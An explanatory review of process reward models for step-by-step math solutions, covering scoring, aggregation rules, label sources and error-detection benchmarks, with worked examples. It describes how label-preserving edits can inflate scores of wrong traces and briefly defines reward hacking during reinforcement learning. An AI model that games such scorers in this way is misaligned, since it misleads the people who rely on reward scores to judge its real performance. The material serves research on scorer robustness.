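# Process reward models for step-by-step math reasoning, and how edited wrong solutions can score higher

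## What a process reward model scores and how the scores are used

A process reward model (PRM) is a model trained to score each step of a solution to a math problem, usually with a number between 0 and 1. Researchers use the scores to pick one solution out of many, to steer a language model as it generates a solution, and to train the language model itself. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared this approach with the simpler practice of grading final answers, using grade-school word problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) applied it to the much harder MATH benchmark and released about 800,000 human judgements of single steps. Several companies have since published PRMs that anyone can download, and most of what researchers know about PRMs' weaknesses comes from those open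 models.

### Traces, steps and scorers

A language model that answers a math problem normally writes out its working before the answer. The whole written solution is called a trace, and the model that writes it is called the policy. The term "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule for choosing the next action in each situation. Here the situation is the problem plus the steps so far, and the action is the next step.

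*Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) defines a step as the smallest unit of operation, a single calculation or deduction. In practice, researchers usually divide solutions into steps by the layout of the text. Uesato and colleagues split traces at line breaks. Qwen, the model team at Alibaba, recommends splitting at blank lines for its own PRM, so one step may be a paragraph with four calculations.

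An invented example will do for most of what follows. A baker makes 48 rolls. She sells a quarter of them in the morning and a third of the remainder in the afternoon. How many has she left? The right answer is 24. A policy writes this trace, and a PRM (the scores are invented too) gives the number at the end of each line:

1. A quarter of 48 is 12, so she sells 12 rolls in the morning. (0.9)
2. 48 − 12 = 36, so 36 rolls remain. (0.8)
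3. A third of 48 is 16, so she sells 16 rolls in the afternoon. (0.2)
4. 36 − 16 = 20, so she has 20 rolls left. (0.3)

Step 3 takes a third of the wrong number. Step 4 subtracts correctly, but from there the damage is done.

An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to the whole trace and learns only from whether the final answer was right. Its training data are easy to label because a program can check the final answer, for example by comparing 20 with 24, without anyone reading the working. But because the label depends only on the final answer, "wrong" doesn't show where the error occurred. A PRM learns from step labels, which are marks given to each step by a human reader or an automatic procedure. For a problem q and a trace with steps s₁, …, sₙ, the score of step i is rᵢ = PRM(q, s₁, …, sᵢ), so it depends on the problem and the steps up to and including step i, but not on later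 steps. In Qwen's version, the user inserts a special marker after each step, and the step's score is the probability that the model assigns to the marker being "positive". One pass over the text yields all the scores.

### Two things a step score can mean

A score of 0.2 on step 3 might mean that the step is probably incorrect, or that the solution is unlikely to reach the right answer from there. Much confusion about PRMs comes from treating these two meanings as the same.

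Suppose the policy restarts from the end of step 3 and samples eight new endings, called rollouts. If two of the eight correct the mistake and reach 24, the chance of success from step 3 is about 0.25. A stronger policy that habitually checks its work might reach 24 in seven of eight rollouts from the same three steps. The chance of success would then more than triple, even though step 3 is just as wrong. Conversely, a flawless first step towards a hard proof may lead to the right answer only once in fifty tries.

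Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, distinguish PRMs from value models. In their terms, a PRM judges whether the current step is correct, which is a fixed fact about the step, while a value model predicts future success, which depends on which model finishes the solution. The survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, also divides step labels into correctness-based and value-based ones, but it calls models trained on either kind PRMs.

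The two open PRMs that appear most often in the robustness literature are one of each kind. In Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which Zhang and colleagues built, a low score is supposed to mark an incorrect step. In Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, from the Chinese company Kunlun, the score estimates the probability of success from that step onward, according to *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026). This classification rests on that paper's account because Skywork's model card does not explain how the developers made their step labels.

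The distinction between judging whether a step is correct and predicting whether the final answer will be correct is less clear in trained models than in theory. Zhang and colleagues kept a training example only when rollouts and a second language model acting as judge agreed on where the error was, and Liu and colleagues therefore class that method as value-based. Earlier, Uesato and colleagues trained an ORM only on final answers, yet its running predictions matched human judgements of the steps better than they matched the final-answer labels it had learned from. They called this somewhat surprising and warned that it might be specific to their dataset. I would not rely on it for harder problems, where solutions with a bad step more often reach the right answer.

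### From step scores to one trace score

Comparing two traces requires a single number for each. *VersaPRM* (2025) describes a PRM as a function that turns a trace of k steps into a list of k numbers. Aggregation is the rule that turns that list into a single number. The table applies four common rules to the rolls trace and to a real one from Qwen's model card, where neighbours decorate a lawn with 18 pink plastic flamingos, repaint a third of them white, and then add 18 more pink ones. The second step counts the six repainted birds as both pink and white, and the trace ends with a difference of 30 between the two colours instead of the correct 24. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores the four steps 1.0, 0.19, 0.98 and 1.0.

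| Rule | Trace score R | Rolls trace | Flamingo trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | min(r₁, …, rₙ) | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| Product | r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ | 0.043 | 0.19 |
| Mean | (r₁ + … + rₙ) / n | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Last step | rₙ | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The PRM gives the step with the flamingo error a low score, so the minimum score reflects the error, while the last score alone makes the solution look perfect. The near-perfect scores after the mistake plausibly come from the training data, from which Zhang and colleagues removed every step after the first incorrect one. The model had no target for steps that follow a known error, and the subtraction at the end looks fine on its own.

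The right rule depends on what the scores mean. If rᵢ is the probability that step i is correct given that the earlier steps are, the product is the probability that the whole trace is correct, and Lightman and colleagues define their trace score this way. They also tried the minimum, but the choice made little difference. When they picked the best of 1,860 traces per problem, they solved 78.2% of their test problems using the product and 77.6% using the minimum. They point out that the product is slightly biased against long traces. Ten steps scored 0.95 each give a product of 0.60, while twenty steps with the same scores give 0.36.

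The minimum and the product are both misleading when the step scores are success probabilities. A correct trace for a hard problem might score 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, because its chance of success climbs as the work gets done. The minimum is 0.2 and the product is 0.056, so both rules penalize the trace for starting with a hard problem. The last score, 1.0, is a sensible summary. Zhang and colleagues make this argument, adding that the estimates should not be multiplied because they depend on each other. In their tests, the last-step rule selected clearly better traces than the product or the minimum for PRMs trained on rollouts, but the order reversed for PRMs trained on human labels or a judge's labels. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) had already reported much the same pattern. The effect is not universal. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), last step and product tied at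 an average of 42.1 with one policy, and scored 24.7 and 23.7 respectively with a smaller one.

Unlike the other rules, the mean has little support from either meaning of a step score. A trace with nineteen steps at 0.9 and one fatal step at 0.2 still has a mean of 0.865. *TrajSelector* (2025) and Skywork's own evaluation nevertheless average the step scores, while Tiwari and colleagues used the last step's score when testing Skywork's PRMs. Practice still varied in mid-2026, when *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) used the product for PRMs trained as correct/incorrect classifiers and the minimum for those with other real-valued scores. A PRM score of 0.8 for a whole trace therefore means little without knowing which rule produced it.

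### What the scores are for

The simplest use is best-of-n selection. The policy writes n traces for one problem, the PRM scores them all, and the user keeps the trace with the highest score. The policy itself doesn't change. Only the ranking of the traces matters, so halving every score would not change the choice. If none of the n traces is right, no scorer can help. A common variant is weighted voting, which adds up the scores of all traces that share a final answer and picks the answer with the largest total. *SCAN* (2025) writes this total as a sum over the minimum or last-step score of each trace. Uesato and colleagues gained about one percentage point from weighted voting over taking the single best trace, while Lightman and colleagues saw no noticeable gain.

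A system can also use step scores before a trace is complete. In beam search, it keeps a small number of unfinished traces, say four. The policy proposes several next steps for each, the PRM scores every extended trace, and the system keeps the best four, repeating this until they reach a final answer. It does not return to discarded traces, even if the PRM scored them wrongly. On the rolls problem, the PRM would compare a continuation that takes a third of 36 with one that takes a third of 48, and a good PRM would lead the system to drop the wrong one before step 4 was written. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) classes beam search as a hybrid because it explores in parallel and builds in sequence. Uesato and colleagues ran the narrowest possible version, keeping one trace and sampling 96 candidates per step for at most 15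 steps. In their early tests of answering problems, choosing step by step raised final-answer errors by one to two percentage points compared with scoring finished traces.

The difference between the two meanings also matters most in search, because a step can be correct without helping to solve the problem. Lightman and colleagues saw this in an early phase of collecting labels, when each solution continued from whichever acceptable step came up. Some solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable remarks that made frustratingly slow progress. A scorer that checks only for errors would not penalize such a run, while one that estimates the chance of success should, in principle, prefer a step that makes more progress.

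The third use is as a reward in reinforcement learning. The policy writes traces, the PRM scores them, and training updates the policy's parameters to make high-scoring traces more probable. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy. *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (2023) trained a policy on aggregated step scores and compared the average, product, minimum and maximum. The maximum reflects the idea that a solution may need only one decisive step. Uesato and colleagues used a less direct loop, expert iteration, in which the policy trains on traces that the scorer has helped to select. Liu and colleagues conclude from the literature that PRMs often beat ORMs at selection and search, but that their advantage is much less clear in reinforcement learning. Best-of-n selection only scores traces from an unchanged policy, whereas reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards whatever scores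 well, even if the high scores are undeserved. When the score rises without the policy getting better at the task, this is usually called reward hacking.

### Edits that should not help

All three uses assume that a higher-scoring trace is a better one. One way to test this assumption is to edit a trace and see how its score changes. The test needs a fixed definition of correctness. A trace is correct if every step is correct, and wrong otherwise. Most wrong traces in the experiments also end in a wrong answer, but a wrong trace can reach the right answer by luck or because two errors cancel.

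A label-preserving edit changes a trace without changing whether it is correct. Tiwari and colleagues reword steps, make them longer or shorter, and reorder the clauses within a step. A corrupting edit makes a correct trace incorrect, for instance by adding an assumption that the problem doesn't give. They also make traces incorrect by keeping the trace and replacing the question, so that a sound calculation about a man's walk to work is paired with a question about the length of a rope. For an original trace τ and an edited trace τ′, they record the change in score, ΔR = R(τ′) − R(τ). A robust scorer should give a ΔR near zero after a label-preserving edit and well below zero after a corrupting one.

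Label-preserving edits can also be made to wrong traces. For example, rewording step 3 of the rolls trace as "one third of the 48 rolls is 16, so the afternoon sales come to 16" keeps the same mistake. If the trace score goes up, this is score inflation, a rise in score that is not explained by any gain in correctness.

A false positive is an incorrect step or trace that the scorer accepts as correct, so the term applies only when there is a cut-off for acceptance. Lightman and colleagues instead use it for a trace that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning and so passes an automatic answer check. Inflation and false positives can occur without each other. For example, a wrong trace whose score rises from 0.20 to 0.35 is not a false positive if the cut-off is 0.5, but in best-of-n selection it now beats a correct trace that the scorer undervalued at 0.30.

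The question is whether a wrong trace τ can be edited into a trace τ′ that is still wrong but scores higher, so that R(τ′) > R(τ). What the edit must do depends partly on the aggregation rule. Under the minimum, it must raise the score of the lowest-scoring step, which in an accurately scored trace is the error itself. Under the last-step rule, it must raise only the final step's score and can leave an earlier error unchanged. Under the mean, adding a few harmless steps that score above the trace's average is enough.

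## Training on human and automated step labels, 2021 to 2025

The mistakes a scorer catches depend heavily on its training labels. Between 2021 and 2025, researchers took these labels first from final answers, then from human readers, and then from rollouts and language models acting as judges. Human step labels cost the most. The cheaper methods label many wrong steps as correct, and a scorer trained on those labels can learn to miss the same mistakes.

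### Labels from final answers

For *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI commissioned GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that each take two to eight steps to solve. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the training problems and sampled 100 traces from it for each one. They then trained a second GPT-3 model, an ORM they called a verifier, to predict whether each trace had reached the right answer. On the test problems, they used best-of-n selection with 100 traces.

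A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier of the same size did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model that answered directly, so the verifier helped about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. The small model's accuracy rose as the verifier ranked more traces per problem, up to about 400, and then fell. With a perfect scorer, extra traces would never lower accuracy. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that a larger pool is more likely to contain wrong traces that fool the verifier, which best-of-n selection then picks. These traces were ordinary samples, not ones written to deceive the verifier. Letting several of the top-ranked traces vote on the answer helped, and the best number of votes was three to five with 100 traces and about 30 with 3,200.

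A large generator with a small verifier did better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues inferred that the verifier may often rely on fairly coarse cues rather than a thorough check. The labels were also flawed, because a trace that reached the right answer through bad reasoning counted as correct. However, in one hand-picked example, the verifier gave a low score to a trace with a right answer and a faulty explanation.

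### Labels from human readers

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind measured the trace error rate, the share of right-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step. In one of their examples, a man called Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The solution reaches the correct total of 12 masks for two days, but it includes the claim that "there are 2 days in a day".

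The PRM's training labels came from annotators, who compared a model's trace with a reference solution and marked the first major mistake. A major mistake was a step that was incorrect or that would have to be undone to reach the right solution. Steps before the mistake were labeled correct, and the mistake and all later steps were labeled incorrect. The rolls trace would therefore be labeled correct, correct, incorrect, incorrect, even though the subtraction in step 4 is right. The training set was small, with 9,856 step labels from 1,560 traces for 530 problems.

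The paper's headline result is a fall in trace error from 14.0% to 3.4%. The 14.0% comes from earlier work by other researchers, who prompted Google's PaLM-540B with a few worked examples. To reach 3.4%, Uesato and colleagues fine-tuned a policy on human-written solutions, trained it against an ORM, and used the ORM to choose the final trace. The ORM used no human step labels, so the fall should not be credited to them. A PRM that only reranked traces gave 3.5%, and a policy trained and reranked with the PRM gave 3.8%. These differences mean little because the annotators judged only 200 problems per model and often disagreed. The 3.4% figure could be anywhere from 0.0% to 6.8%, depending on whether one annotator or two had to report an error.

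The gap is wider for policies that saw only a handful of human-written solutions. When such a policy was trained on final answers alone, its trace error was 12.4% even after an ORM reranked its output, compared with 5.5% when the ORM also supplied the training reward. These ranges also overlap, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The ORM probably did well because its predictions matched the human step labels on 85% of steps, but matched its own outcome labels on only 77%. The human dataset was also so small that Uesato and colleagues started the PRM from the ORM's parameters, so the comparison between the two was not fully independent.

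Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, GPT-4, harder problems and far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, covers 75,000 traces for 12,000 problems from MATH. Readers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were valid but doubtful or unhelpful. Before starting, each reader had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test problems. Readers stopped at the first negative step, so PRM800K has no labels for the steps after it, whereas Uesato and colleagues had marked all of those as incorrect.

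Labelling stopped at the first mistake to save labour and to make the comparison with outcome labels fairer. Both kinds of label carry the same information about a correct trace, but for a wrong one the step labels add only the location of the first mistake. Labels beyond that point would have given the PRM a further advantage.

A PRM learns little from obvious errors, so the researchers mostly gave labellers "convincing wrong-answer" traces, which the current PRM scored highly but which ended in a wrong answer. The PRM must therefore have misjudged at least one step in each. The researchers then retrained the PRM on the new labels and repeated the process for ten rounds. As a result, only about 14% of the labelled traces end in a correct solution. In a smaller experiment, choosing traces this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as sampling them at random. But when the researchers also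 retrained the model that picked the traces, training became unstable and the results were no better.

The PRM that solved 78.2% of the test problems at best-of-1,860 beat both the ORM and majority voting, which picks the most common final answer without any scorer. The ORM did only slightly better than majority voting. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a review of ways to improve models after training, puts the PRM's improvement over outcome supervision at about 8%. The PRM's lead grew with the number of traces, and the decline that Cobbe and colleagues had seen after 400 traces did not appear. But on the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly with more samples, while the PRM's did not.

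Lightman and colleagues also tried recent exams that the models could not have seen in training, with 100 traces per problem:

| Exam | Problems | Majority vote | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10/12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

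The ORM did worse than simple voting on all three AP exams. On the AMC competition problems, the hardest in the set, the PRM beat the ORM by three or four problems.

These results do not isolate the effect of the labels, because the ORM learned from a different set of traces, about ten times as large and sampled at random. To separate the two factors, the researchers used the large PRM to label data for smaller models, which all trained on the same traces and differed only in the kind of label. Step labels beat outcome labels at every dataset size. Outcome labels from the large PRM, which passed a trace only if it judged every step correct, beat labels from checking the final answer. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that the location of an error is useful information. It may also explain the near-tie that Uesato and colleagues found, because the two methods perform about equally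 when there are few step labels and many outcome labels.

Even this PRM made mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls of different colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the two bags are to have the same contents again. The trace counts five favourable outcomes, one per colour, and answers 1/6. But after Alice's move Bob has two balls of the same colour and can return either, so the answer is 1/3. The PRM accepted the counting step. The claim that five colours give five ways sounds plausible, and a reader has to recount the outcomes to see the error.

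### Labels from rollouts

Most research groups can't pay for 800,000 human judgements. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the readers with rollouts. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer, which they could estimate with nothing more than a language model and an answer key. For step i of a trace, the procedure is:

1. Give the problem and steps 1 to i to a second model, the completer.
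2. Sample N endings, each with a final answer a₁, …, a_N.
3. Compare these answers with the known answer a*.
4. Turn the result into a label. The hard label is 1 if at least one aⱼ equals a*, and 0 otherwise. The soft label is the share of the N answers that equal a*.

In the earlier rolls example, two of the N = 8 endings sampled after step 3 were successful, so the step's soft label is 0.25 and its hard label is 1. Training on the hard label would therefore teach the PRM that taking a third of 48 was correct. Step 4 ends the trace with the wrong answer, 20, and leaves nothing to complete, so its label is 0. The hard labels for the whole trace are 1, 1, 1, 0, which place the error at step 4, a correct subtraction, although a careful reader would place it at step 3.

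Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their definition adds some noise, but found it good enough to train on. They labelled about 170,000 traces for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH, and trained on the hard labels because these fit a standard language-model pipeline. When they used their PRM to choose among 256 traces from a LLaMA2-70B model, they solved 44.5% of a 500-problem sample of MATH, against 40.4% with an ORM and 39.4% with a majority vote. With traces from DeepSeek-67B the lead was smaller. The PRM reached 47.0%, the ORM 45.3% and the majority vote 45.4%. Using the step scores as a reward raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, while an ORM reward raised it to 31.3%. These tests grade only the final answer, so they don't measure whether the PRM correctly identified which step was wrong.

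Running eight rollouts from every step still takes a lot of compute. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, which uses binary search to find the first error with fewer rollouts. Suppose a trace has eight steps and the first error is at step 7. OmegaPRM starts with rollouts from the midpoint, step 4. At least one succeeds, so it treats the first four steps as correct and searches the second half. At least one rollout from step 6 also succeeds, but none from step 7 do, so it labels step 7 as the first error. With eight rollouts at each point, this takes 24 rollouts instead of 64. In general, for k rollouts per point and M steps, the number of rollouts grows with k log M instead of kM.

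OmegaPRM also saves its rollouts in a tree and labels them as new traces. It favours rollouts that start from a promising point but end in a wrong answer, for much the same reason that Lightman and colleagues showed their readers convincing mistakes. Luo and colleagues collected more than 1.5 million step labels without human annotation. Their PRM, with weighted voting, raised Google's Gemini Pro from 51% to 69.4% on the same 500 MATH problems. Most of this gain came from sampling many traces, since a plain majority vote over 64 of them reached 67.2%.

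The binary search assumes, as its inventors state, that there are no false positives or negatives along the way. If the first error is at step 3 but one rollout from step 4 happens to reach the right answer, the search moves on to steps 5 to 8 and never returns. It then labels step 3 as correct and places the first error at a later step. A method that checked every step would have had another chance to catch the error when it checked step 3.

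### How a wrong step passes

How often a wrong step gets the hard label "correct" depends on how often the completer still reaches the right answer from it. Suppose it does so 20% of the time, perhaps because it redoes the calculation or because the slip doesn't affect the answer. The step is labeled "correct" if at least one of eight rollouts succeeds. All eight fail with probability 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17, so the wrong step is labeled "correct" with probability 1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.83.

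More rollouts make this worse. With 16, the chance of passing the wrong step rises to 0.97. A stronger completer also makes it worse, because it recovers more often. The obvious remedy is to require more than one success, but a stricter rule has its own cost:

| Chance that one rollout succeeds | Passes if at least 1 of 8 succeeds | Passes if at least 4 of 8 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.15 | below 0.001 |
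| 5% | 0.34 | below 0.001 |
| 20% | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.996 | 0.64 |

The figures in this table do not depend on whether the step is correct. In a very hard problem, the completer may reach the right answer from a correct first step only 2% of the time, and even the lenient rule would then label that step "incorrect" in 85% of cases. The strict rule would mislabel a correct step with a 20% chance of success 94% of the time. No threshold can separate a wrong step from a correct one if the completer succeeds equally often from both. Soft labels avoid the threshold but have the same problem, because two such steps with a 20% success rate would both get about 0.2, give or take 0.14 from sampling noise.

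The 0.83 applies to a wrong step with a 20% recovery rate. If recovery rates vary across wrong steps and only average 20%, a smaller share passes. For example, if half the steps are beyond recovery and the completer recovers from the other half 40% of the time, about 49% pass. Real recovery rates depend on the problem, the error and the completer, so the calculation shows how the fault arises but not how common it is.

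Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on three million examples with eight rollouts per step. They raised the threshold, the success rate a step had to exceed to be labeled correct, from zero to 7/8. As it rose, the PRMs got steadily worse at both choosing answers and finding errors. They therefore advise anyone who has to rely on rollouts to use the lenient rule, which lets recoverable mistakes through. Presumably the stricter rules did more harm by marking good steps on hard problems as bad.

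*Rewarding Progress* (2024) instead defines the reward of a step as the chance of a correct answer after the step minus the chance before it. If the completer succeeds 90% of the time after step 2 of the rolls trace and 25% of the time after step 3, then step 3 gets a reward of −0.65, even though its hard label is very likely "correct". A step that only repeats the question gets about zero. A good first move on a hard problem, which raises the chance from 2% to 10%, gets +0.08, whereas a soft label of 0.10 would make it look like a mistake.

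The paper measures this change with a separate model, the prover, which must differ from the policy that is searching or learning. A prover that always solves the problem would give every step a reward of zero, and so would one that never solves it, so a useful prover's chance of success has to depend on the quality of the step. Search with scorers trained to predict progress was more than 8% more accurate than search with ORMs, and 1.5 to 5 times more compute-efficient.

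Progress handles recoverable errors better than a hard label does, but it is noisier. If the chances of success before and after a step are both near 50% and each is estimated from eight rollouts, the difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of 0.25, although a model trained on many such estimates can average out some of this noise. Progress also still depends on whether the trace is likely to reach a correct answer, so a step that asserts a true intermediate result for a bad reason earns a positive reward because it makes success more likely.

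### Rollouts, judges and readers compared

Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team criticized rollouts after their own attempt to use them failed. They had gathered about 500,000 problems with known answers, sampled six to eight traces for each and labelled the steps with eight rollouts. The resulting PRMs could not beat a majority vote over eight traces, and they were worse at locating errors than a PRM trained on the much smaller PRM800K.

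So the team compared label sources, training a 7-billion-parameter PRM on each. One source was a judge, the general language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which read each trace and marked the steps. The team tested each PRM on best-of-8 selection, averaged over seven benchmarks, and on ProcessBench, where the PRM must identify the first wrong step in a trace or report that all steps are correct. The ProcessBench F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on wrong traces and the accuracy on correct ones, so a PRM that marks every step correct scores zero.

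| Source of step labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human readers (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

A majority vote scored 66.2 on the first test, ahead of all four. The three PRMs trained on Qwen's data or on PRM800K ranked in opposite orders on the two tests. The human-labelled PRM was the best at finding errors by ten points but the worst of the three at choosing answers, though only by a point.

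Qwen's own rollouts and the judge can be compared most directly because both labelled the same traces. The rollout labels gave a higher F1 on easy GSM8K problems (74.0 against 60.9) but a lower one on olympiad problems (19.4 against 39.4). The advantage of the human labels is harder to interpret, since PRM800K also differs in its problems and in the model that wrote its traces. Still, a PRM trained only on MATH problems reached an impressive 50.7 on the olympiad set.

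On Omni-MATH, the hardest part of ProcessBench, both PRMs trained on rollouts missed most errors, but only one also rejected many correct traces. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data found the first error in only 4.0% of wrong traces and approved 95.0% of correct ones. The one trained on Qwen's rollouts found the first error in 12.1% of wrong traces and approved only 54.4% of correct ones. Labels that mark recoverable errors as correct and good steps on hard problems as wrong could produce both patterns, although the experiment doesn't trace individual verdicts to individual labels.

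The fix was the filter mentioned earlier, which keeps an example only if the rollouts and the judge agree on the error. About 40% of the 860,000 examples passed, and a PRM trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. The rolls trace shows why this might work. The rollouts place the error at step 4 and a competent judge would place it at step 3, so the filter discards the trace. A trace with a right answer and a wrong step passes the filter with a false label only if the judge also misses the error.

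But the filter doesn't correct the labels it rejects. By the same logic, it tends to remove recoverable errors from the training data, so the PRM sees few examples of them. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes SCAN as an attempt to detect and correct noisy labels instead. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that rollouts also give little control over which errors appear and where, and it uses a symbolic checker to build wrong traces to specification.

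Hard and soft labels performed about equally well before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterward. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to soft labels giving many correct steps a value below 1, which blurs the distinction between correct and incorrect steps that the PRM is supposed to learn.

With filtered data, their released 7-billion-parameter PRM reached 67.6 on best-of-8 selection, finally ahead of the majority vote, and 73.5 on ProcessBench. The 72-billion-parameter version reached 69.3 and 78.3 on the same tests, while Qwen's ORM of that size scored 68.9 and 38.9. The two larger models were therefore only 0.4 points apart on best-of-8 selection, despite a gap of nearly 40 points on ProcessBench, which measures the ability to find errors.

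One reason is that best-of-8 selection counts a trace as correct if its final answer is right, even when some of its steps are wrong. When Zhang and colleagues had people check right-answer traces from a Qwen model, a substantial share contained wrong steps, and the share grew with the difficulty of the problems. A PRM that correctly gives such a trace a low score can only hurt its own best-of-8 result. The researchers then collected the 521 ProcessBench traces with right answers and wrong steps. Averaged over the four parts of the benchmark, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data found the error in 3.8% of them, Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM in 27.8%, the one trained on PRM800K in 38.2%, and the two released Qwen PRMs in 53.9% and 58.1%.

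Zhang and colleagues also found that in four open PRMs, including Skywork's and the original Math-Shepherd model, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of traces. Under the minimum rule, the final step then decides the score of the whole trace, and the PRM works much like an ORM. Zhang and colleagues explain that developers had tuned these models for best-of-n selection, which checks only answers.

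The training labels may be a simpler cause. If every earlier step in a wrong trace is recoverable, the final step is the first from which no rollout can reach the correct answer, so it is often the first to be labeled zero. The other two models in the group, both called EurusPRM, learned from whole-trace outcome labels, which also depend only on the final answer. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, and they may both be true. Either way, the PRM has learned to give low scores mainly at the end of the trace, so a mistake in the middle can keep a high score.

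## Tests of error detection, 2024 to 2026

Best-of-n accuracy depends only on final answers, so it does not measure how often a PRM misses an error. Since late 2024, several research groups have built test sets that record where the errors are. Language models made some of these errors on their own, and researchers planted the others. Researchers made some of the planted errors plausible on purpose, but did not select or adjust them to get a high score from a PRM.

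### ProcessBench and the first error

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 traces for problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models wrote the traces, eight from Qwen and four from Meta's Llama family. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the earliest error in each trace. They did not mark later steps, because it is unclear whether valid algebra on a wrong number counts as correct.

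Three annotators read each trace, and up to two more were added when the first three disagreed. Zheng and colleagues kept a trace only if three annotators gave the same verdict, and they discarded about 30% of the traces. Among the wrong Omni-MATH traces they kept, the first three annotators had agreed on only 47.8%. The discarded traces were probably harder to judge, so the benchmark may be easier than it would have been with them included.

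The F1 score is the harmonic mean, 2ab / (a + b), of the accuracy on wrong traces (a) and on correct ones (b). On wrong traces, only flagging the exact step counts as correct, so a PRM that flags step 4 of the rolls trace instead of step 3 is marked wrong. The Qwen team's PRM trained on PRM800K located the error in 29.8% of wrong Omni-MATH traces and passed 86.3% of correct ones. Its F1 is 44.3, below the plain average of 58.1, because a harmonic mean stays closer to the lower number.

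The table gives F1 scores for three PRMs and two general OpenAI models that Zheng and colleagues prompted to find the first error.

| Scorer | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen PRM trained on PRM800K, 7B | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
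| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

Skywork's PRM was slightly better than the PRM trained on PRM800K on grade-school problems, but less than half as good on olympiad problems. On Omni-MATH, it found the first error in only 14.0% of wrong traces and accepted only 41.9% of correct ones. Zheng and colleagues had set its cut-off on GSM8K, but this explains little of the poor result, because the best possible cut-off for Omni-MATH raised the F1 only to 23.1.

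ProcessBench suggests that rollout labels may become less reliable on harder problems. Among solutions with a right final answer, 3.5% contained an error on GSM8K and 51.8% did on Omni-MATH. On very hard problems, a right answer is therefore weak evidence that the steps are sound, whether it comes from the original solution or from a rollout.

Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 78.3 on ProcessBench in 2025, and other PRMs have found that hard to beat. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still reported the strongest overall result in its comparison for Qwen's PRM, although its own method did 4.2% better on the MATH part. Qwen's PRM may have an advantage on ProcessBench because the same team built the benchmark and used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to divide the traces into steps, and that model was also the judge for the PRM's training labels. But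 o1-mini, a general reasoning model with no special training for the task, had already averaged 87.9 in 2024.

### PRMBench and planted errors

ProcessBench doesn't record what kind of error each trace contains. For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite correct PRM800K traces to include a particular kind of error. Their test has 6,216 traces and 83,456 step labels, and the PRM must judge every step. Volunteers checked a tenth of the traces and found more than 92% of the edits correct and reasonable, so a few percent of the labels may be wrong.

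The PRMScore combines two F1 scores, which differ from the one in ProcessBench. The first is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of accepted steps that are correct, and recall, the share of correct steps that the PRM accepts. The second, the negative F1, is calculated the same way from incorrect steps and rejections. Song and colleagues define the PRMScore as a weighted sum of the two, and their published results are consistent with equal weights. For Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM, the two scores are 91.5 and 39.4, which average to 65.5.

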